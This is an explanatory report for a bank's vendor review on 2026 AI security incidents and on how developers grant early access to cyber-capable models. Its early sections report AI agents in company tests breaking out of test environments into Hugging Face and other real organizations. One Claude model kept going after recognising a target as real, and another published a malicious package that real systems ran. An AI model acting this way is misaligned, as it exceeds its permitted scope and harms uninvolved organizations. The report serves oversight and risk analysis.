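- **July 19:** A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connects its agents to the break-in.

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, before anyone knew who was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. This was sensible vendor assessment, but the threat turned out to come from OpenAI itself.

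METR's inside review had come closer to predicting the incident than any other check in the previous sections. But its conclusion about rogue deployments was a general warning, and METR had not reported a flaw in this server. To find the flaw, someone would have had to attack the test environment from the inside, as the agents later did. OpenAI now plans regular automated attacks on its own research systems.

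The June 27 alert worked, but the staff who saw it judged that the test could continue. An auditor can examine that kind of decision by picking a few old alerts and asking who looked at each one, what they concluded and whom they told.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs for similar cases. It found six in which a Claude model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organizations in all. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions for each test told the model it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment.

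In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It continued even after its reasoning identified the system as real. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped after concluding that the company was real.

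The package case shows that a bank could be hit by the agents of an AI company from which it has never bought anything. The model didn't target the victims or have any information about them, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out. They downloaded the package in the ordinary course of their work.

Random sampling would have been a poor way to find these six runs. An auditor who picked 3,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 12% chance of including even one of the six, and would have needed to pick about 55,000 for a 95% chance. But anyone who had tried to open a website from one of the test machines would have discovered the underlying mistake in a minute.

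Both companies tested their models without the safeguards that customers get, and both say those safeguards would have caught or blocked the behavior. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that the bank's own assistant would do the same, but better evidence of how the companies supervise their research.

### Why questionnaires have few questions about agents

Vendor questionnaires grew out of the worry that an outsider or a dishonest employee would steal the customer's data from the vendor, so most of their questions are about how that data is handled. Anthropic says its tests run on separate machines with no access to customer data, so a reviewer who traced where the data went would not have found them. Audit reports have a similar gap because they cover the services a vendor sells, which don't include research tests.

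An agent also doesn't fit the usual idea of an attacker. It works inside the company with credentials the company gave it, but has no employment contract, background check or manager. Even the newer questions about AI mostly treat the model as something to protect. For example, the threats Bregkou names for the Cloud Security Alliance's model security controls are all attacks on the model.

The forms are also based on experience, which was very limited until this summer. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face case the first known attack by a group of AI agents acting without authorization. Future forms will probably cover such attacks.

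However, simply adding a question wouldn't help much. If the bank had asked in June whether the vendors' test environments were cut off from the internet, Anthropic would probably have said yes in good faith. OpenAI might have given the same answer, since an internal team had seen the problem but the people in charge of security didn't understand it. The bank would do better to ask for evidence:

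- When did someone last try to break out of the test environment, and how far did they get?
- Could a model under test reach any system that holds customer data?
- Who has the authority to stop a test at three in the morning, and when did someone last use it?
- Does the vendor check its testing partners' machines itself, or rely on what the partners tell it?

### How customers found out

The first warning usually came from outside the AI company. Mixpanel alerted OpenAI, Hugging Face announced its own breach, reporters revealed the use of Mythos Preview, and Cathedral reported itself. Anthropic found the six test runs itself, but only after OpenAI's case prompted it to look. The earliest run was from April, and the two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 hadn't noticed anything.

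OpenAI told its customers about the Mixpanel breach 17 days after Mixpanel learned of the theft, but only one day after OpenAI received the data. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly a day after it made the connection, but eight weeks after its agents first reached the internet without permission. Anthropic told the affected organizations three days after it had identified all three incidents, and told the public three days after that. By these figures, both companies disclosed incidents quickly once they understood them, but were much slower to notice them.

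First announcements were also incomplete. Three weeks after its Mixpanel statement, OpenAI added that the breach had affected some ChatGPT users as well as API users, although it said it had notified all of them at the start. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI (2026) first described the main model as "pre-release". A week later it said it had never planned to release that model, and that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. The bank should check a vendor's statement for updates after about a month, before it closes its review of the incident.

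The victim of a security incident can be a better source of information about it than the vendor. Hugging Face published a 23-page report in July, when OpenAI had offered only seven bullet points, as Forlini (2026) complains in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more information, according to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*. On August 26, OpenAI published its full technical report, which is unusually candid and provides most of what outsiders know about the missed warnings.

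Anthropic has not named the organizations its models broke into, and a spokesperson declined to identify them to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It has a good reason to protect them, but this means the bank can't tell whether one of its own suppliers was among them. The bank could ask its suppliers directly, or use its contracts to require them to report such incidents.

### Why a count of incidents is a poor ranking

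The incident counts in the table (four for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and none for Google) don't show which vendor is most secure. The table includes only incidents that a company detected and announced, and companies differ in how much they detect and how much they announce. Suppose, with invented figures, that one vendor has five incidents, detects four and announces all four, while another has ten, detects three and announces one. The second vendor would have the lower count despite having twice as many incidents.

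If Anthropic hadn't reviewed those 141,006 runs, its record would look cleaner today, but its security would be no better. Google may be absent from the table because it had fewer incidents, searched less thoroughly or disclosed less, and these seven cases don't show which.

The cases are also a biased sample for judging how well the checks work. When an auditor finds a weak setting and the vendor fixes it, there is no incident and usually no news coverage, so a list of breaches includes almost none of the checks' successes. Even without this bias, seven cases would be too few to estimate what share of problems the checks catch, and they differ so much that an average would mean little.

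Hindsight also makes the last column of the table look more impressive than it should. The problem was the internet connection on one group of machines, but a large vendor has many thousands of settings like that one, and an auditor would have to choose which to test without knowing which would cause a problem.

The bank can still learn something by asking every shortlisted vendor to list its last few security incidents, including minor ones, and to say when it detected each one, fixed it and told the people affected. A vendor that describes several small incidents with dates is probably watching its systems closely. If a vendor says it has never had an incident, the bank should ask how it would know.

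## How AI companies grant early access to new models

A new model has no incident record, so a buyer has to use it to judge it. In 2026, some companies got access well before others because they were large customers or product partners of the developer, because they did security work, or because the US government approved them by name.

| | Commercial preview | Restricted security program | Government-approved list |
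|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The developer | The developer, with the US government for Anthropic's top tier | The developer, subject to government approval |
| Published criteria | Apparently none | Requirements for each tier | None |
| Conditions | Preview terms, with fewer promises about security | Identity checks, account security, approved uses only | Mostly unknown |
| How long it lasts | Usually until general release | Until the developer withdraws access or retires the model | From June 26 into July for GPT-5.6 |

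### Commercial previews

Companies most commonly get early access by invitation. Large customers try an unreleased model on their own work and tell the developer what breaks, while product partners build it into tools they want ready on launch day. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's testers found its November models communicated more clearly than earlier versions. Developers don't seem to publish criteria for these invitations. They probably choose customers based on how much they spend and how useful their feedback will be, so a mid-sized bank can do little except ask its account manager.

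Other buyers mostly hear from early users through the developer's announcements. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes praise from Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk, and Snyk's chief innovation officer calls the partnership "a strategic necessity". These companies know more about the model than most buyers do, but they are OpenAI's partners, and a company is unlikely to include complaints in its own launch announcement. The bank would learn more by calling one of them and asking what went wrong.

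### Project Glasswing begins

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It offered the model through Project Glasswing, a program open only to approved organizations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners. Nine are technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

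Anthropic reasoned that models this good at hacking would soon spread, possibly to people who would misuse them, so defenders should get a chance to find and fix flaws first. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Anthropic chose these examples, but the maintainers have patched both flaws, so outsiders can check that they were real.

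The partners initially paid little or nothing because Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, the price would be $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Mythos 5.2, the current version, costs $8 and $40. A scan that reads ten million tokens of code and writes one million tokens of findings now costs $120, down from $375. A bank could easily afford either, so getting approval has always been a bigger obstacle than price.

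### What Glasswing's members had to share

Anthropic asked partners to share information and good practices with each other "to the extent they're able", which leaves each partner a lot of discretion over what to share. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on the lessons learned, the flaws fixed and whatever else it could disclose.

For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash. When Anthropic later reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches, which proves that Anthropic knew about the flaw in April and hasn't changed the details since. Withholding the details is reasonable because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. But a bank outside the program could not tell from a hash whether the flaw was in software it used.

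### From 50 members to a general program

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On June 2 Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. The new group included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware companies, as well as vendors whose code many others rely on.

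Anthropic selected the new members by how much damage an attack on their code could do. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how it reached that figure, and it didn't name the new members there. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that a small number of Indian organizations had joined but didn't name them. A bank that wants to know whether its software suppliers are members will have to ask those suppliers.

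About a week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). Only vetted partners received Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart. After the government had both models suspended in June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for "a set of US organizations" with the government's approval, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Membership in an international program had not guaranteed access to Anthropic's newest model.

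In August Anthropic added a less direct route to Mythos 5. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, could now use the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reported that the product was in public beta for Claude Enterprise customers. A bank with an Enterprise contract could have Mythos 5 look for flaws in its code without joining Glasswing, which may be enough for the bug-fixing half of the bank's plan.

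On October 6, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which any paying customer can apply to, and began moving Glasswing's members into the program's highest tier. Independent researchers can now apply for the lowest tier and use Mythos models on an ordinary paid plan. Six months earlier, only about 50 organizations had access to a Mythos model.

Early members kept an advantage, however. Anthropic now says that operating critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organization for the top tier, and that the lowest tier suits most such operators. A water company that joined Glasswing in June would have moved to the top tier for current models without another review, while a similar company that applied in December would probably start in the lowest tier. This difference is due to when each company joined and may have little to do with what either needs.

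### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started with a wider group than Anthropic. While Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to a few dozen organizations, OpenAI was adding tiers to Trusted Access for Cyber, a program in which users who pass stricter checks get models with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as an attempt to make the tools widely available to defenders while keeping attackers out. The top tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI also gave to US and UK government testers, according to SecurityBrief UK.

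OpenAI's May announcement shows how the levels differed. When a user asked for working attack code for a published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the code and tried it on a test server, but declined to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, also tried to run the code against a live target. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and that this version might not outperform the ordinary model on every test.

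Outsiders therefore missed less under OpenAI's program than under Glasswing. Companies without trusted access could still use GPT-5.5 for everything except some security work, so they could learn how well the model wrote code or handled customer questions, while companies outside Glasswing couldn't use Mythos Preview at all.

In August OpenAI reorganized the program under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends the Blue tier for most defenders and reserves specialized security models for the Red tier. To decide who gets access, OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion probably favors a security firm with thousands of customers over a bank protecting only itself. OpenAI also warns that a contract or purchase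 doesn't guarantee access.

Approval for one model doesn't automatically cover the next. Organizations in the Red tier can use GPT-5.6 Cyber but need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI launched on November 5 (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). OpenAI will also remove the preview version of GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, so customers still using it will have to move to another model and test again.

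### The GPT-5.6 preview

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and expected that it might have to stagger the release. It had not expected the government to approve customers one by one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

The limit applied to all three versions, including Luna, which OpenAI built to be fast and cheap. OpenAI believed that even Sol, the strongest version, was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks, and that it fell below the "critical" risk level in the company's safety framework. The government may have judged the risk differently, but it published neither its reasons nor its criteria for choosing the 20 companies. Companies not on the list couldn't tell whether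 they had failed a test or had never been considered.

OpenAI cooperated with the process but objected to it publicly. It argued that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and defenders. It also said that cooperating was the quickest way to a broad release. GPT-5.6 became generally available in July. OpenAI had a commercial interest in selling to more customers, but its objection is still a good one. If the delay was meant to keep GPT-5.6 from helping criminals, it also kept the model from nearly every company they might attack.

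### How the autumn models came out

| Model | Date | Ordinary customers | Approved organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | "In the coming days" | Some Daybreak organizations first |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | No access | A small set of vetted organizations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 5 | No access | Red tier organizations with a separate approval |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, through verification programs |

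By autumn, the wait for a general-purpose model was much shorter. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that some Daybreak organizations would get Astra first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would follow within days. Companies without approval now mostly miss out on the versions with fewer safeguards. Two days before the launch, Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that only a limited group of testers would get Astra's full power. Similarly, only the Red tier gets fewer refusals from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, while even Blue tier members get the standard safeguards.

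Anthropic's November release included Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but only approved organizations can use Mythos. A bank can use Fable to test how the model handles account questions, and the results should mostly apply to Mythos as well. But it can't use Fable to learn how Mythos would behave when asked to attack the bank's own network.

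It is less clear whether Google gave any customers early access to Gemini 4 and, if so, how it chose them. Gemini 4 Carbon was available in time for Anthropic to include it in its November comparison of models, though without a cybersecurity score.

### The vendor assesses the customer

To join a security program, the bank has to answer the kind of questions it normally asks its suppliers. The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets these requirements:

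| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analyzing malware, checking reported flaws | Authorized attacks to test defenses | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security the organization must confirm | Multifactor login, API keys replaced every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, background checks, company devices and limits on outbound traffic | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
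| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

To get Red Team Access for its own testers, the bank would have to show that it has a security program. It could use a SOC 2 Type II report or an ISO 27001 certificate, the same documents it asks Anthropic for. Anthropic would also want the team's name, leader and rough size, along with professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report. It prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a screenshot usually isn't enough. The bank's reviewers could apply the same standard to evidence from vendors.

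Anthropic keeps prompts to Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and the program generally requires this retention. To take part, a bank whose reviewers had insisted on quicker deletion would have to relax that demand, unless it already had an exemption. Anthropic is working on a way for eligible customers to keep the stored data in cloud systems they control.

OpenAI also has strict account requirements. Individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber had until September 1 to set up a hardware-backed passkey, a login method that resists phishing, or they would go back to the ordinary models, according to IT Brief New Zealand. For organizations, the legal terms are the bigger burden. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of the application form, makes a false answer a material breach of contract. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without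 a refund. If someone misuses the customer's approved credentials and a third party makes a claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual cap on its liability.

The bank's lawyers should compare these terms with what the vendor will sign in return. A vendor that sends mid-sized customers to a page of ready-made documents expects them to guarantee that their answers are true and to report important changes. This is partly justified, because one dishonest member could use the model to attack thousands of people. But the vendor can also impose these terms because applicants want access more than it needs any one applicant.

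### Why a vendor might refuse

A well-run organization can still fail vetting. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says Anthropic considers the laws an organization operates under, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. An applicant may also fail because it cannot prove who it is.

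None of these reasons necessarily means the applicant has poor security. A supplier may be missing from the program because it is based in a country that isn't eligible or because it never applied, so a bank shouldn't assume that the supplier failed a check. A refused applicant can apply again after seven days, but the new application goes to the same company that refused it.

### Whether admission shows that a customer is ready

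Some members advertise that they were approved. Elisity, which sells tools for dividing a company's network into isolated parts, said it was the first vendor of its kind to make its participation public.

Early access is evidence that a company has decent account security, especially in the higher tiers. Some of the rules don't depend on the customer's honesty. Anthropic's software keeps a workspace (a separate area of a customer's account) inactive until its login settings meet the requirements, and if an organization exceeds its user limit, all of its workspaces lose their special access. Stealing access from a company that follows these rules would be harder than stealing it from one that leaves a permanent key in its source code.

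But much of the rest is self-reported. Anthropic asks organizations to "attest" to controls such as background checks, and their answers deserve the same skepticism as a vendor's. The two-day target for Defense Access doesn't leave time for an audit. As Elisity itself explains, approval also covers only the organization and the uses it declared, so Anthropic has accepted a description of some work without judging everything the company does with AI.

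The requirements also deal mostly with misuse. They cover who has access, whether an outsider could steal that access, and whether the work is legitimate. To use the model safely, a company also has to limit what the model can change, check its work, and fix the flaws it finds. In its June announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. A company with three engineers and 2,000 new findings could pass every check on its logins and still be unable to handle the findings.

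Glasswing's selection rule makes admission an even weaker sign of readiness. Anthropic chose the June group because attacks on them could be catastrophic, so selection reflects their importance and almost nothing about how well they work. A hospital supplier with old software and an overworked security team might be an excellent choice because of those weaknesses. It was sensible to help such organizations first, but a customer who treats membership as a mark of quality has misunderstood why members were admitted.

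The bank's plan includes an assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts, but neither program's ordinary approval covers customer-facing services. Anthropic requires a separate application for each such service and doesn't yet accept products that customers can prompt directly. OpenAI tells members not to turn Daybreak on for customer-facing applications. Even a bank in the highest tier would have to run its own tests to show that the assistant was safe.

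### Who else could choose

The companies that sell the models currently also decide who gets the strongest versions. UC Today's *What Is OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber?* argues that this makes a company's defenses depend on one supplier's access rules and plans. If a bank builds its security work around a Mythos model and Anthropic then narrows its access, the bank can't buy the same model from another supplier. It could get approval from both Anthropic and OpenAI in advance, but it would have to pass two reviews and follow two sets of account rules.

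An independent body could reduce this duplication by checking each applicant once and sharing the result with several developers. In April, Anthropic suggested that a third-party body that includes business and government might be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing "in the medium term", but it didn't say that the body should choose the projects' participants. Developers might also resist taking the blame when a customer someone else approved misuses their model. And if developers funded the body, it would have a reason to please them, as auditors do with their clients.

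*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a three-tier system of access to AI models, run by regulators. Anyone could use the small teaching models in Tier 1, even anonymously. Tier 2 would serve researchers and businesses, with registration and identity checks that get stricter as the models get more capable. Tier 3 would hold the strongest models, which vetted organizations would use through monitored services, and nobody could download the weights.

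A regulator would rate each AI system from 1 to 3 on capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the stakes of the field it works in (*D*), and its declared purpose and safety record (*S*). The system's tier is the highest of the four ratings:

*T* = max(*T_C*, *T_A*, *T_D*, *T_S*)

A moderately capable research agent might get a 2 for capability, a 1 for its field and a 2 for its purpose. If it could act for long periods without supervision, it would get a 3 for autonomy, which alone would put it in Tier 3. The rule stops a developer from offsetting one serious danger with three lower scores. Toh and Jain would let developers declare a system's purpose and supply evidence of its safety, but an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would check both and assign the tier.

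The plan's main attraction is that the same published rules would apply to every developer. A regulator also has no sales target, so it has less reason to favor large customers. However, the formula only classifies AI systems, and deciding which customers should get access is harder. Under the plan, access to Tier 3 would depend on legitimate need, organizational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse. These criteria are sensible, but they don't establish whether a regional bank should get access before a water company, or what either would have to prove. Anthropic's list of accepted certificates is more useful to an applicant.

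The plan could also take models away from people who have them now. In Toh and Jain's scheme, declaring a harmless purpose can't lower the tier set by a system's capability. A strict reading would put Fable 5.2 in Tier 3 because it is at the frontier, even though Anthropic has added safeguards and sells it to everyone. A regulator could rate the model and its safeguards together, but would then have to judge how reliable the safeguards are, and Toh and Jain admit that the science of evaluating models is still young.

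A regulator would also face a heavy workload. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced security tools. If a regulator spent one working day on each of 200,000 applications, it would need about 900 reviewers for a year, and many of them would need skills that the developers also want. A regulator could use quick automatic checks for most applicants, as Anthropic may already do for its lowest tier, but it would then learn roughly as little about those applicants as Anthropic does.

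Toh and Jain concede that restricting frontier models concentrates power, that weights leak, that some developers will publish theirs anyway, and that regulators would have to coordinate across borders. The autumn's dispute over British testing suggests how hard that coordination would be. During the dispute, the US was asking developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. If the institute had been in charge of access tiers then, it could have approved every bank in London without having any new American models to give them.

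## How early access changes a company's view of its own risk

Suppose two banks of similar size run similar systems, but only one got Mythos Preview in April 2026. That bank could use the model to find weaknesses in its own code, while the other could learn only that code in general was weaker than most people had thought.

| Question | Admitted bank | Excluded bank |
|---|---|---|
| Which flaws does our code have? | Scans the code and checks the findings | Uses older tools, public models and hired testers |
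| How often is the model wrong? | Counts false alarms on its own code | Reads the rates that others report |
| Could an attacker use a flaw? | Lets the model attack a test copy | Reads the system card and public tests |
| How long would repairs take? | Times its staff on real findings | Guesses from earlier patches |

The excluded bank could read about Mythos Preview's test results. Anthropic says the model was the first to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multistep attacks. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that in Anthropic's own tests, the model produced a working attack on the first attempt more than 83% of the time. The bank's executives could reasonably conclude from these results that attackers would soon need less skill, but they couldn't tell whether their own payment system had a few serious flaws or hundreds.

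Other organizations' experience is a poor guide too, because the rate of false alarms varies so much from one body of code to another that a bank can learn its own rate only by running the model on its own code. Cloudflare thought the model gave fewer false alarms than human testers. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, analyzed 34 reports from Anthropic, found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, and confirmed six as low severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analyzing compiled programs, found no false positives among 372 reports (pancake (2026), in *Myths in R2Land*).

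With access, a bank can also estimate how many flaws its scans miss. Suppose one scan finds 200 flaws, a second finds 150, and 100 of them appear in both. The second scan found half of the first scan's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. If its 150 are half, the total is roughly 300. The two scans found 250 different flaws, so about 50 remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because two scans by the same model tend to miss the same difficult flaws.

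Scanning can make the admitted bank look less safe than the excluded bank when their risk registers are compared, even if it is safer. Suppose both banks start with 400 serious flaws. The admitted bank finds 300 and fixes 100, so its register lists 200 open flaws and its systems contain 300. The excluded bank's register lists ten, but its systems still contain all 400.

### The US banks that had Mythos Preview

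JPMorganChase was the only bank that Anthropic named at the launch. By April 20, the chief executives of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had told investors that their banks also had the model, and sources had told Reuters that Bank of America and Citigroup had it too, according to Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. S&P Global (2026) adds Bank of New York Mellon, bringing the total to at least six US banks by early May.

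Some banks without the model asked whether JPMorganChase had received an advantage. No eurozone bank had access as of May 8, according to S&P Global's source. The Dutch bank ING was instead working with technology suppliers in the program, and the Swiss bank UBS was in close contact with suppliers testing the model. Japan's largest banks got access later, but many European and UK banks still lacked it in the summer, according to FStech's *Jamie Dimon likens Claude Mythos risks to giving civilians ‘ballistic missiles’*.

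The best account of what the US banks found is Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (May 12, 2026). It relies on unnamed sources and gives no count for any single bank. One source said Mythos was finding several hundred to thousands of flaws of low to moderate severity. Several said it was expert at chaining minor flaws into a serious one. For example, if one flaw reveals valid usernames and another allows unlimited password guesses, an attacker could combine them to get into an account.

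Security teams usually rate flaws one at a time and postpone fixing those with low ratings. If the model can chain these flaws together, a bank's backlog of minor flaws is more dangerous than the ratings suggest. An excluded bank could learn this from the news, but only a bank with access could find out which of its own minor flaws formed a chain.

The banks with early access fixed in days some flaws that they might previously have left for weeks, and sources expected them to take systems offline more often as a result. They also came under pressure to replace old software that its makers no longer supported, which takes much longer. Alexandra Mousavizadeh of the research firm Evident told American Banker, in *'Knock on wood'*, that big banks had said they would need a year to create the necessary updates.

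Companies needed time and effort to make use of early access. Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike told Reuters that his team spent "a solid entire weekend" working out how to use the model before looking for bugs. Allison Sagraves, the founding chief data officer of M&T Bank, told GARP (2026) that most institutions aren't set up to handle so many findings. A bank without early access might therefore have overestimated what it would have gained from the model in the first weeks.

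The model also helped a partner bank, which Anthropic doesn't name, detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls.

### How the findings reached smaller banks

For about the first five weeks of the program, a confidentiality agreement restricted what partners could tell outsiders. An Anthropic spokesperson said the partners had asked for this, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*. That is plausible, since few companies want others to know about security flaws they haven't fixed. But the agreement also meant that a large bank might be unable to warn a smaller one running the same software.

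In the week before May 18, Anthropic began telling partners that they could share findings, tools and code at their own discretion, according to teiss' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. Representative Josh Gottheimer had pressed for the change in a letter. American Banker wrote that JPMorganChase could formally share its findings with community and regional banks for the first time. However, Reuters had reported on May 12 that large banks were already helping smaller ones prepare. The large banks may have passed on general warnings, or Anthropic may have already begun to relax the terms.

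Partners are allowed, but not required, to share what they learn. In a June letter, Representative Maxine Waters asked the heads of six large banks how they were sharing the flaws and their solutions with other US institutions (House Financial Services Committee Democrats, 2026). She complained that the banks hadn't briefed the committee.

Other banks gain little from learning about a flaw in a large bank's own payment code, except as an example of a common mistake. If the flaw is in a database that hundreds of banks use, the large bank should tell the company that maintains the database, which can fix the flaw for everyone. Sending the details to hundreds of banks before a fix exists would risk a leak.

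Smaller banks can get more from the methods that large banks develop. Instructions for scanning old banking software or prioritizing 1,000 findings help attackers much less than the details of an unfixed flaw. But a bank without a comparable model would have to use those instructions with a public one.

### How many of the 10,000 flaws got fixed

By May 22, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Anthropic hasn't published how many of those the partners confirmed or fixed, but it gave examples. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, and Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Palo Alto Networks, which usually announces fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, announced 26 in one day.

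The detailed counts cover a separate project in which Anthropic itself scans open-source software. The November figures come from a public Anthropic dashboard (2026).

| Stage | May 22, serious flaws only | November 2, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
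| Patched | 75 | 629 |

Reviewers confirmed most of the candidates they checked, but by November they had checked only about 17%. The rest could contain a much larger share of false alarms. The severity of the flaws is also uncertain. In May, reviewers agreed that 1,094 of the 1,752 flaws they had checked, or 62%, were serious. At the same rate, about 6,200 of the partners' 10,000 findings would be serious, though the partners may have removed some weak findings before reporting them. Later data suggest a similar gap. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

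Maintainers had patched about 14% of the reported flaws in May and 12% in November. These rates don't show whether patching improved, because they cover different groups of flaws. The May figures cover only serious flaws, and 3,225 of the November reports went to maintainers without outside review. Many of the November reports were probably also too recent for maintainers to have fixed the flaws.

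Critics of Glasswing often quote a lower number of fixes than Anthropic's 629. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217, with only 15 new ones since September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to what each company counts as a fix. VulnCheck counts the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed", while Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers released a fix, even if they never answered the report. By Anthropic's count, fixes rose by 208 between VulnCheck's September and November reviews, from 421 to 629. Each company has a reason to prefer its own figure, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models.

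VulnCheck is right that repairs lag far behind discoveries, and Anthropic agrees. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need time to design patches. The 629 fixes are less than 2% of the candidates.

These figures don't measure how quickly banks fixed their own code, because outsiders can't see what partners repair privately. A company can usually fix its own software faster than an outsider can persuade a volunteer to fix theirs. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product, for example, used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The open-source figures are most useful to the admitted bank as a warning to schedule repair time before it starts a large scan.

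### Commey's formula for a head start

Early access helps defenders only if they finish their repairs before attackers get an equally good model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple way to estimate the chance of this. His formula describes a period in which selected defenders have a model before its public release:

*P* = *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

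- *P* is the chance that a defender has protection in place before an adversary gets an equal capability and before the window closes.
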